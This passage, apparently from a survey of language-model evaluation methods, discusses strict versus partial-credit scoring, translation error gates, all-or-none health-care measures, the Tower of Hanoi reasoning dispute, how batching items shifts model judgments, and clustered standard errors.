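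The parts of a computer program depend on each other, and people usually run it as a whole, so LongProc, like many benchmarks, counts generated code as correct only if it passes every test. But a failed test shows a developer where to look, and some faults take five minutes to fix. The strict rule therefore suits code that is used without review better than a first draft.

Formal proofs fit the rule best. They are written in a language that lets a computer check every step, and the checker accepts or rejects the proof. A proof with 999 valid steps out of 1,000 doesn't establish its theorem until someone repairs the remaining step. The faulty step is easy to find, so only the theorem's dependence on every step justifies the strict score.

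Proofs in ordinary language have no such checker, and many contain slips that don't matter. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts with PhD-level training examine 888 proofs by language models. The experts distinguished fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones, such as slips in notation, which need only a small correction. Some earlier datasets recorded only the first error in each proof. Kong and colleagues rejected this method because a trivial slip often comes before the error that ruins the proof.

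Automatic graders do not reliably distinguish serious errors from minor issues. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated things like customary omissions or choices of notation as serious errors. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

Kong and colleagues trained a grader for new proofs, ran it eight times on each proof, and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. On a held-out set of 94 proofs, this raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77% to 85%, and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted only from 81% to 79%. If the eight runs had been independent, the share of valid proofs accepted would have fallen to about 19%, so the runs must mostly accept the same proofs.

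For instruction following, researchers often report a strict score alongside an item-level score. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a minimum number of words. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of responses that follow every instruction, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions followed. GPT-4 scored 76.9% at the prompt level and 83.6% at the instruction level, while PaLM 2 S, a smaller model, scored 43.1% and 55.8%. The gaps are modest because the prompts started out with only one to three instructions each. With 20 independent instructions per prompt, an instruction-level accuracy of 83.6% would mean a prompt-level accuracy of about 3%.

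IFEval also has a loose version of both scores, which gives credit if any of eight variants of the response passes, such as one without asterisks or without the first line. Without it, a model that ended an email with the required sentence in bold type would fail. But the loose version wrongly passes a response that is over a word limit if deleting a line brings it under.

None of these scores depends on which instruction the model broke. If a program has to read the response, ignoring an instruction to use JSON makes the response unusable, while a stray comma in an essay may not matter. Averaging the scores doesn't fix this. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the mean of all four, which would be 81.3 for GPT-4. That mean isn't a proportion of anything and doesn't correspond to any particular loss.

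Even a strict score can be well above zero by chance. In *DIAL* (2026), five open models received the IFEval prompts without the instructions, and their responses still met the prompt-level standard about 10% of the time.

### Critical errors in translation

Professional evaluators of translations often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that gives each error a severity. The usual weights are 0 for a neutral error, 1 for a minor one, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The score is

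100 − 100 × (minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical) / number of words.

This is an additive loss in which a critical error counts as much as 25 minor ones. Because the formula divides by length, a critical error lowers the score by 11.6 points in a 215-word text but only 1.25 points in a 2,000-word one. *XToM* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, set its pass mark for translations at 95. A 2,000-word text with four critical errors could still reach it.

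A gate fails any text with a critical error, whatever its score. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) compares results with and without a gate. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated 20 passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen, half from a theoretical work and half from a collection of drug recipes. The passages had about 215 words each and the pass mark was 87, so a translation whose only error was critical would pass without the gate.

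| Translations | Mean score | Pass rate without gate | Pass rate with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical work | 95.2 | 97% | 87% |
| Drug recipes | 79.9 | 63% | 43% |
| Drug recipes, without the three hardest passages | 93.1 | 86% | 62% |

Without the three hardest passages, the recipes' mean score is only two points below the theoretical work's, but their pass rate with the gate is 25 points lower. The remaining 21 recipe translations had eight critical errors, and the 30 translations of the theoretical work had five. These counts are small, and specialists sometimes had to negotiate how serious an error was.

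Zainaldin and colleagues recommend the gate for readers who can't check a translation against the Greek, for whom one mistranslated drug name can make the whole text unusable. They consider the score alone more suitable for experts, who could spot and correct an isolated error.

### All-or-none measurement in health care

Doctors debated a similar question about the quality of care long before language models. If diabetes patients need five things and a clinic provides each one 95% of the time, only 77% of patients get all five, assuming the omissions are independent. In 2006, Nolan and Berwick argued for measuring the share of patients who receive everything they need.

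Critics objected that all-or-none measures hide large differences. Van Matre described three diabetes patients: one received all five elements of care, one received almost all and one received none. Such a measure treats the second and third patients alike. Chelmowski pointed out that a foot examination a week late counts the same as one several years late.

Nolan and Berwick (2006), in their reply *All-or-None Measurement of Health Care Quality*, conceded that their example measure, chosen to separate Van Matre's first patient from the second, couldn't separate the second from the third. They answered Chelmowski that any yes/no measure of a continuous quantity loses information, and recommended all-or-none scoring for steps that are naturally yes or no, such as prescribing a needed drug. Clinicians had complained that they were already trying as hard as they could, and Nolan and Berwick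 replied that trying harder was not the answer. Their main argument was that measuring all the steps together makes failures of organisation easier to see and puts pressure on the institutions that should be supporting their staff.

A later study supports the critics on low scores. Weng, Hess and Lipner (2011) scored 2,822 physicians on ten measures of diabetes care, using the records of 63,869 patients. They compared an average of the measures met, weighted by importance, with a strict score, the share of patients who met all ten. The mean was 71% for the weighted average but only 10% for the strict score. If each measure were met independently 71% of the time, about 3% of patients would meet all ten, so success clustered here too. For 982 physicians, or 35%, no patient met all ten. The strict score put them all at the bottom, although 132 were in the top half under the weighted average.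 The strict score was also less reliable, at 0.78 against 0.91 on a scale where 1 means that a different set of patients would give the same result. The two methods agreed much better at the top, where 200 of the best 282 physicians under the strict score were also in the top tenth under the weighted average.

An all-or-none measure can also reflect how difficult the cases are. US hospitals must report how often they complete SEP-1, a set of steps for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* describes SEP-1 as an all-or-none measure that requires antibiotics, blood cultures and a blood test for lactate within three hours. In *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (2025), a study of 590 patients, those who received the full set seemed less likely to die. The difference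 disappeared after the researchers accounted for the patients' condition, because patients whose treatment missed a step tended to be older, sicker and harder to diagnose. Similarly, a model can fail a batch of invoices mainly because the scan was poor.

Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2018), in *The problem with composite indicators*, criticise the "textbook outcome", a measure of colon cancer surgery that gives a patient 0 for any bad result, so a longer stay in hospital counts the same as death. They propose ranking the outcomes by harm. But an average can also get the weights wrong. One US safety index originally gave pressure ulcers 18 times the weight of hip fractures after surgery, because ulcers were more common.

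### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Moves in a puzzle depend on each other about as strictly as items can. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models for complete solutions to four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. A program carried out the moves and accepted a solution only if every move was legal and the puzzle ended in the right position.

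Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, which was around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Including the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of fundamental limits in how such models reason.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 disks, and some responses ended early with a note that the pattern continues. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, so every response to those versions scored zero. Lawsen also asked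 several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks and reported very high accuracy, but ran too few trials to give firm figures.

Shojaee and colleagues then revised the paper. They dropped the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks and River Crossing from six pairs upwards. They describe the larger River Crossing puzzles as less suitable for testing planning, without mentioning that these were unsolvable. They rejected the request for a program because they wanted to test whether models can carry out the steps themselves. Their best evidence that output limits didn't cause the failures is the position of the first error. With eight disks, models typically went wrong around move 40 of 255, long before they could have reached the limit. Models also mostly failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

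Small errors adding up at a constant rate can't explain why long solutions fail. With an error rate of 2.5% per move, the first error would come at about move 40 on average, but the model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time. It also made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with ten. The error rate must therefore rise as the puzzle grows.

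Later experiments gave mixed evidence about why models fail on these puzzles. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so long outputs were not the only problem. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the same model handled 100 pairs with a four-seat boat but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. Raju and Netrapalli gave models an explicit rule for every move in the Tower of Hanoi and saw the same collapse. The results fit their curve for accumulating errors, which they take as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

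*LEAD* (2026) found that most of the models' errors in the Tower of Hanoi came from choosing the wrong move. In a puzzle with jumping checkers, most came from choosing a correct move and then writing down the resulting position incorrectly.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. They requested one move per call, discarded responses with signs of trouble such as a wrong format, and repeated each call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability

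p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

At 99% accuracy per vote, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of finishing all 20 disks without an error, and a lead of four gives 99%. Relatively small models without reasoning were enough. The earlier scores of zero at eight or more disks therefore resulted from asking one model for the whole solution, and they didn't show that language models can't follow the procedure.

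Meyerson and colleagues also discuss the objection that real tasks can usually succeed despite a few errors. They reply that a zero-error test forces developers to deal with rare faults they would otherwise overlook, and that some safety-critical systems can't tolerate any errors.

### Errors in the reference

No output could have passed the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, which are an extreme case of a more common problem. Ordinary references have errors scattered through them, and under exact match these errors limit the score that a correct model can get. If a share e of the reference items is wrong, and the errors are independent, a model that gets everything right will match the reference on only about (1 − e)^n of outputs with n items each. With 1% of the reference wrong, a perfect model passes about 37% of 100-item outputs and about 0.7% of 500-item outputs, although its item-level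 score is 99%. A model that repeats the reference's mistakes, perhaps because it learned from the same source, would score higher than the perfect one.

This is a serious objection to strict scores on unaudited references, but a wrong payment still does harm. If one error really makes the whole output unusable, the share of perfect outputs is the right thing to measure, and the evaluator needs a better reference to measure it. An item-level score measures something else, so using it would hide the problem.

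The audit that takes the least work checks only the items where the model and the reference disagree. If each has 1% of its items wrong, independently, a 100-item batch has about two disagreements, so a person checks two items instead of 100. This misses errors that the model and the reference share, so auditors should also check a random sample. To be 95% confident that a perfect model would pass at least 95% of 100-item batches, they would have to check about 5,800 random items and find no errors in the reference. About 300 items with no errors are enough to be equally confident that a perfect model's item-level score would be at least 99%.

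### Rules between the extremes

Most compromises either exempt some errors from the strict rule or allow a limited number of them. The table applies three such rules to outputs A, B and D of the invoice register, and to a new output with five misspelled customer names. The gate requires every invoice to be present with the right amount.

| Output | Gate on amounts | At most one wrong or missing record | At least 98% of values right |
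|---|---|---|---|
| A: one wrong digit | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| B: one record missing | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| D: all amounts wrong | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Five misspelled names | Pass | Fail | Pass |

For a payment run, only the gate gives sensible results. It corresponds to the mixed loss, with V for a wrong amount and c for a misspelled name. It works only if the evaluator can identify the critical items in advance. Errors in the reference still matter for those items, but if only the amounts are critical, auditors have 100 values to check instead of 500.

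Allowing a set number of errors makes sense when all items matter about equally and the user can tolerate a few mistakes. If each of 100 items has a 1% chance of being wrong, 37% of outputs are perfect, 74% have at most one error and 92% have at most two. Allowing errors also means that fewer correct outputs fail because of mistakes in the reference. If 1% of the reference is wrong, a perfect model would pass 74% of 100-item batches with one mismatch allowed, compared with 37% with none.

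A percentage threshold, like the BLEU threshold for copied passages, allows more errors as outputs grow. At 98%, the figure used in DELEGATE-52, it would allow two wrong values out of 100, but 79 out of the 3,986 in the investment report. WideSearch's success rule allows none at any length. Thresholds also treat nearly identical results differently. Barclay and colleagues cite a stroke care rating that puts hospitals with median treatment times of 29:59 and 30:01 minutes in different bands. They recommend a sliding scale between the thresholds.

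For dependent steps, the position of the first error is often more useful than a pass or a fail, because everything before it may still be usable. An evaluator can also learn more about the model from it. If errors are independent and each of n steps is right with probability p, the evaluator learns about every step up to and including the first error, which is (1 − p^n)/(1 − p) steps on average. For 100 steps at 95% accuracy, that is about 20 steps, so the position keeps 20% of the information in a full set of item scores, while exact match keeps 3%. At 99% accuracy, the position keeps 63% and exact match keeps 58%.

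The position of the first error matters little in a list of unrelated records, because a wrong amount on invoice 3 does no more harm than one on invoice 98. In proofs and other texts with many harmless slips, the evaluator should record the first fatal error, as Kong and colleagues did.

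## How does batching itself change the answers?

When a model labels 25 comments in one response, its label for the twelfth comment can depend on the other 24. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. By the time the model labels comment 12, it has read all 25 comments and written 11 labels. If x is the text of all the items and y₁ to yₙ are the answers, the model writes a particular list of answers with probability

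p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Items in a batch can affect each other through their texts and through the answers the model has already written. Sinha et al. and Amit et al. showed that early errors make later ones more likely. In labelling tasks, even a correct answer can influence later ones.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, describe a school science question about how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition. A student correctly answered that the optimum lies within the range. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, marked this answer correct when it was the only answer in the prompt. It marked the same answer partly correct in two random batches of 25 answers and correct in a third. Each time, it gave its chosen grade a probability of at least 85%.

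### Decisions that change with the batch

Xie and Alanwar measured how often this happens when models rate the harm in social media comments, grade short science answers, and guess a review's star rating from its text. Each task had 2,000 items, and they turned each rating into a yes/no decision, such as whether a comment is harmful enough to flag. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into batches three times. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain the differences.

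The flip rate is the share of items whose decision differs between two conditions. If an item gets a "yes" in a share p of all possible batches, its decision differs between two random batches with probability 2p(1 − p). An item that gets a "yes" in 90% of batches therefore flips 18% of the time.

Even trivial changes to a prompt flip some decisions, so Xie and Alanwar also measured baselines. They kept the batches the same but renamed the items (from "c0" to "m0", for example), reworded the instruction, or ran the prompts one at a time instead of in parallel. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed in a new random batch, with the largest baseline in brackets.

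| Model | Harm | Science answers | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 (4.6) | 12.9 (4.7) | 3.9 (2.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 (6.2) | 11.7 (4.6) | 3.6 (1.7) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0 (4.4) | 10.7 (4.2) | 2.9 (1.4) |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7 (5.9) | 21.7 (8.4) | 3.5 (2.1) |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2 (6.5) | 15.6 (8.0) | 2.9 (1.3) |

On harm and science answers, a new batch changed 11–22% of decisions, with an average of 14.8%. These rates were 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points higher than the largest baseline.

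Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions on the same two tasks, 4.2 to 9.1 percentage points more than their baselines. Larger models weren't consistently more stable, since Qwen3-32B changed about as many harm decisions as Qwen3-8B. The main study doesn't cover commercial models, but Xie and Alanwar had earlier tested a closed moderation model on two sets of Chinese comments. Putting 16 comments in each request instead of one changed 9.2% and 10.7% of its decisions, while repeating the same batches changed less than 2%.

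Decisions based on star ratings were much more stable because the task is easy. A new batch changed the rating for 16–21% of reviews but the decision for only 2.9–3.9%, because most changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the threshold. This effect was smaller than the minimum that Xie and Alanwar had set in advance, so they claim a general effect only for ambiguous judgments. On those tasks, even items that a model judged with high confidence on their own flipped 6–21% of the time, compared with 14–38% for items judged with low confidence.

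*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) reports changes of a similar size in a practical task. Models read titles and abstracts to decide which of 6,642 studies belonged in five literature reviews. Moving from one study per prompt to batches of 20 changed 5.6–26.7% of decisions by Llama 3.3 70B, depending on the review, and 1.3–14.0% of those by GPT-5-mini. The researchers did not repeat the single-study calls, so some of these decisions might have changed even without batching.

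When judging studies in batches, Llama included more of them in the four reviews where at most 17% belonged. In the fifth review, where 53% belonged, its inclusion rate fell by 25 percentage points. Llama may tend towards including a middling share of each batch, but one balanced review is thin evidence for this. Adding the true share of studies that belonged to the batch prompt changed none of its 6,642 decisions.

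### Why accuracy hardly moves

Xie and Alanwar compared the ratings with human labels using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item, such as a harmful comment, gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On harm and science answers, batching changed the AUROC by only −0.033 to +0.010 relative to single-item grading, so a team that checked only AUROC would probably approve batching.

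Stable accuracy is compatible with many changed decisions because two sets of answers can contain different errors. If a share e₁ of decisions is wrong in one batch arrangement, e₂ is wrong in another, and e₁₂ is wrong in both, then

flip rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂.

Suppose each arrangement gets 30% of the decisions wrong, and 22.5% of all decisions are wrong in both. Both arrangements have 70% accuracy, but they differ on 15% of the decisions.

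Turning a score into a yes/no decision also magnifies small changes. Suppose a language model gives each item a score and answers "yes" above a threshold. If the batch accounts for a small share D of the variance in scores, and half of the items are above the threshold, the share of decisions that flip is about √(2D)/π. With D at 1%, 4.5% of decisions flip, and with D at 10%, about 14% do. The loss in AUROC is roughly proportional to D, so it stays small. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, but the statistical model behind it predicted several other patterns in the data to within a percentage point on average.

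AUROC can also miss a shift that affects many items in the same direction. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of the comments when it judged them alone and 31% in batches, while its AUROC rose slightly. In a separate sample, 654 comments targeted people because of their race. Gemma flagged 58% of these alone and 35% in batches, whereas GLM-4-9B flagged 49% alone and 55% in batches.

The screening study has a similar case, in a review with 71 relevant studies among 2,048. Batching raised Llama's F2 score, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight, from 0.37 to 0.46, but 85 decisions got worse and only 29 got better. The published counts imply that Llama added 29 relevant and 72 irrelevant studies to its selection and dropped 13 relevant ones. A researcher who mainly wants to avoid missing studies might accept that trade, but couldn't tell from the higher F2 alone that 13 relevant studies had been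 dropped.

### Order, position and neighbours

To find out what causes the flips, Xie and Alanwar changed some features of the batches and kept others fixed. The results are for Qwen3-8B on harm, averaged over the three divisions into batches.

| What changed for an item | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Order of the other items and the item's own position | 12.8% |
| Order of the other items and which items they were | 13.0% |
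| All three | 14.9% |

Changing an item's neighbours adds 2.1 points to the effect of reshuffling the same batch, and changing its position adds 1.9. Most of the remaining 11 points come from the order of the other items. Subtracting flip rates separates these effects because a flip rate is twice a variance, and variances from independent causes add up, apart from a term for how position and neighbours interact.

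Flip rates depend on how many items are close to the threshold, so Xie and Alanwar also estimated how much each factor contributed to differences in the underlying scores. Across the five models and two tasks, the order of the other items accounted for 42–69% of the difference between two random batches, the item's position for 9–32%, and the choice of neighbours for 1–25%, with an average of 15%. A follow-up experiment in which each batch was graded in nine orders gave a more precise estimate of 11–22% for the choice of neighbours.

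Order may matter so much because it determines which answers the model has already written when it reaches an item. When the other items changed places, only 4% of decisions changed at the first position, where the model hasn't written any answers yet, compared with 10–12% at the later positions tested.

Xie and Alanwar tested the two routes directly by stopping a response just before the answer to one item, editing the text so far and letting the model continue. Replacing the earlier answers with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions. Replacing the neighbours' texts changed 9–26%, and replacing both changed 9–22%. The two effects overlap. They may also be inflated, because the models were less certain when the answers didn't match the texts.

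### What voting removes

One possible remedy is to grade each batch in several random orders and take the majority decision for each item. Xie and Alanwar measured how many flips between two random divisions into batches remained after this voting.

| Orders per batch | Flips that remained |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71–76% |
| 5 | 60–69% |
| 9 | 52–60% |

Running each batch in nine orders and voting on the answers takes nine times as much compute and still leaves more than half of the flips. Voting can't remove the effect of an item's neighbours, because the batch contains the same items in every order. It also reduces the remaining flips slowly. Averaging the scores from m independent orders divides the variance by m but the number of flips only by about √m, and a majority vote does slightly worse. Even if neighbours had no effect, nine orders would leave an estimated 42–45% of the flips.

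Voting over different random batches also varies which items are graded together. This makes decisions more stable, but they don't converge on the ones the model makes when it grades each item alone. Decisions from a single batch differed from single-item grading 10.9–19.8% of the time, and majority votes over 15 batches still differed 8.4–17.8% of the time. Batching therefore shifts some answers consistently as well as adding noise.

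That shift sometimes improves the answers. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority over 15 batches matched the human label on more than half of the disputed items. Single-item grading is still a useful point of comparison because its answers can't depend on unrelated items.

Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt, with the instructions cached. Ignoring output tokens, this costs less than grading in uncached batches of k items if cached tokens cost less than 1/k of the normal price. For example, if cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, grading items one at a time is cheaper than grading them in uncached batches of fewer than ten.

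### Accuracy at different batch sizes

Even small batches change many decisions. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions on harm and science answers differed from those made one item at a time, and with 50 items, 12–23% differed. In many tests, accuracy instead holds steady up to some batch size and then drops.

For short labels, batches can be quite large before accuracy drops much. Pipal and colleagues found batches of 25 to 100 tweets safe for most models. Six of the eight models they tested stayed within two percentage points of their single-tweet accuracy up to 100 tweets per prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even at 1,000. Google's and Alibaba's models had lost three to four points at that size. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27–36 points at batches of 250 or more, partly because many of their responses were unreadable. Hida and colleagues cite a study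 of literature screening in which GPT-5-mini found a stable share of the relevant studies up to batches of about 150 to 200, but far fewer in larger batches.

These results don't contradict the high flip rates, because Pipal and colleagues measured accuracy and used only one random order of the tweets. At the largest batch sizes, some of their figures are also based on one or two responses.

Xu and colleagues saw sharp losses at much smaller batch sizes, in tests of three Qwen3 models with up to 64 items per prompt. Accuracy was fairly stable below about 16 news stories or eight mathematics problems, then fell steeply. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, declined most, and in batches of more than 50 it sometimes produced repetitive or malformed text. Model size is probably part of the explanation, as is the work per item, since a mathematics problem takes several steps and a news story needs only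 a label.

An experiment by Pipal and colleagues supports the second explanation. In batches of 25 tweets, they asked for up to 25 labels per tweet instead of one, and accuracy fell by 1.6 to 6.1 points for seven of the eight models. When they asked for four labels and padded the prompt to the same length with background text, the models did as well as with a normal four-label prompt, so the extra labelling caused the loss rather than the longer prompt.

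Batching can even raise the accuracy of reasoning models. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on 13 benchmarks. Going from one to 15 questions per prompt cut average reasoning from 2,950 to 710 tokens per question and raised average accuracy from 75.0% to 78.2%. Accuracy rose partly because shorter reasoning made the models less likely to keep rechecking a correct answer until they ran out of tokens, which counted as a wrong answer.

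The gain in accuracy is less certain than the reduction in tokens. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, and one of them, SciTab, accounts for more than a third of DeepSeek-R1's improvement. Its SciTab score rose from 71% to 97%, while o1's rose by one point. Both models are almost two years old, and newer ones may waste less reasoning on easy questions.

Medium-sized batches worked best in a study of simulated surveys, where the items are related. In *SCBO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models predict a person's answers to survey questions from a demographic profile and some of the person's other answers. On the World Values Survey, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was most accurate with about 8 to 16 questions per prompt. With larger batches, accuracy levelled off or fell slightly, but every batch size tested was better than single questions.

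This improvement depends partly on which questions are batched together. The method groups questions by topic and lets all questions in a batch share their example answers, so each prediction can draw on more information about the person. Grouping questions at random instead reduced accuracy more than removing any other part of the method. One answer should influence another here, because a person's view on religion is useful evidence about their view on same-sex marriage, but in grading, one student's grade shouldn't depend on another student's answer.

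### The best batch size depends on the metric

The best batch size for a model can depend on the metric, as a study of grammar correction shows. For *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) had seven models correct 4,384 sentences, mostly written by learners of English, in batches of 1 to 120. They measured precision and recall by checking each model's edits against reference corrections. Their main score is F0.5, which gives precision more weight than F1 does. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro follow in percent, with F1 calculated from precision and recall.

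| Sentences per prompt | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | Sentences left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 55.5 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 60.2 | 50.4 | 58.0 | 54.9 | 34.1 |
| 15 | 63.0 | 45.2 | 58.4 | 52.6 | 42.6 |
| 60 | 64.2 | 40.5 | 57.4 | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| 120 | 64.9 | 37.8 | 56.8 | 47.8 | 50.5 |

As the batch grew, Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer edits. A larger share of them were correct, but the model missed more errors. Precision was highest at 120 sentences per prompt, F0.5 at 15, and recall, F1 and an automatic fluency score at one. Someone who wants to leave a learner's text alone unless it is clearly wrong would choose a larger batch than someone who wants to catch every error.

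The differences in F0.5 are small, and Karpo and Chernodub ran each setting only once, so 15 sentences per batch may not be the true optimum. The changes in precision and recall are much larger and fairly steady. They are larger still for Qwen3-8B, whose recall fell from 32.8% to 11.4% as the share of sentences it left unchanged rose from 44% to 81%. Its F0.5 peaked at five sentences per batch and was a third lower at 120.

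Two models didn't follow this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more of the needed corrections in large batches, with recall rising from 36.5% to 40.7%, and its precision was highest in batches of five sentences. Gemini 3 Flash's recall stayed at about 53%, while its precision rose slightly as batches grew to 30 sentences and then fell below its starting level.

Karpo and Chernodub suggest that a model given more sentences has less attention for each, so it corrects only the most obvious errors. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fit Claude Sonnet 4.6 well. A run of unchanged sentences in the model's own output might also make it more likely to leave the next one unchanged. Replacing the model's earlier answers partway through a response, as Xie and Alanwar did, would help separate the two explanations.

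## How should variation across configurations be reported?

Each of Karpo and Chernodub's scores comes from a single run of one configuration, meaning one combination of model, prompt, batch size, item order, decoding settings and software.

Evaluators usually express a score's uncertainty as a standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score on an unlimited number of similar items. For accuracy p on N independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). It includes only the variation from what is sampled anew for each item, so it omits uncertainty from anything held fixed throughout the test.

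| Source of variation | How to measure it | Covered by a standard error over items? |
|---|---|---|
| Which items are in the test | Compare scores between items | Yes |
| Repeated runs | Run the same configuration again | Yes, for a score from one run |
| Which items share a batch, and their order | Reshuffle the items | Only if the calculation groups items by batch |
| Prompt wording | Reword the prompt | No |
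| Decoding settings, such as temperature | Change the settings | No |
| Hardware and software | Use another machine or program | No |

Some researchers report only the spread over repeated runs, which leaves out the variation due to the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question. Suppose two models answer 100 true/false questions, and each gives the same answers on every run. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Neither score varies between runs, but another 100 questions could easily change either score by five points, so the two-point difference doesn't reliably show that the second model is better.

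### Items from the same batch

Suppose a test has 1,000 invoices in 40 batches of 25, and the model reads 90% of them correctly. If errors were independent, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.9 percentage points. But errors cluster within outputs. Survey researchers correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering raises the variance:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per batch and ρ is the correlation between two items in the same batch. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2. The 1,000 invoices count as about 122 independent ones, and the standard error grows by a factor of √8.2, from 0.9 to 2.7 points. The 95% interval widens from 88–92% to 85–95%.

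Adding batches reduces this error much more than making each batch longer. With 80 batches of 25 invoices, the standard error would be 1.9 points. With 40 batches, it would stay above 2.6 points however many invoices each contained, assuming ρ stayed the same.

An evaluator can skip estimating ρ. With batches of equal size, the standard error is approximately the standard deviation of the 40 batch accuracies divided by √40. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that also handles unequal groups, and applies it to tests with several questions about each passage. On one of these tests, DROP, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes clustered standard errors from a table of item results.

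Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used school mathematics problems generated from templates to test how much clustering matters. Between random draws of 100 problems, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates, with ten problems each. In the ten-template case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

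The design effect alone underestimated the growth in this spread by 13–21%. The test with 100 templates used a large share of the available templates, which made its scores vary less than the formula assumes. After Qiu corrected for this, the predictions were typically within a few percent.

Estimating the clustered error from the test itself works badly when there are only a few groups. Qiu took 40 programming tasks from a single software project and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole projects. The intervals never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample. Qiu's remedy is to take ρ from earlier results. An evaluator with only three long documents could likewise take ρ from results on similar documents.

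Running the same 40 invoice batches five times gives 200 results, but they aren't independent. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each question first, then computing the standard error over questions. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, four runs halve the variance of the score, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

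Lowering the temperature makes the model choose likelier tokens more often, which reduces variation between runs, but Miller advises against using it for this purpose. At temperature zero, the model always answers a true/false question correctly if it used to do so 60% of the time, and never does if it used to do so 40% of the time. In the same example, the variance between questions triples, and averaging over runs can't reduce it.

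When two configurations process the same batches, the evaluator should compute the difference for each batch and then the standard error of those differences. Hard batches tend to lower both scores, so much of the variation cancels out. Wang gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the evaluator treats the scores of two typical models as unrelated, they must differ by about 11 points for the result to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to 2–4.

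### When no output is perfect

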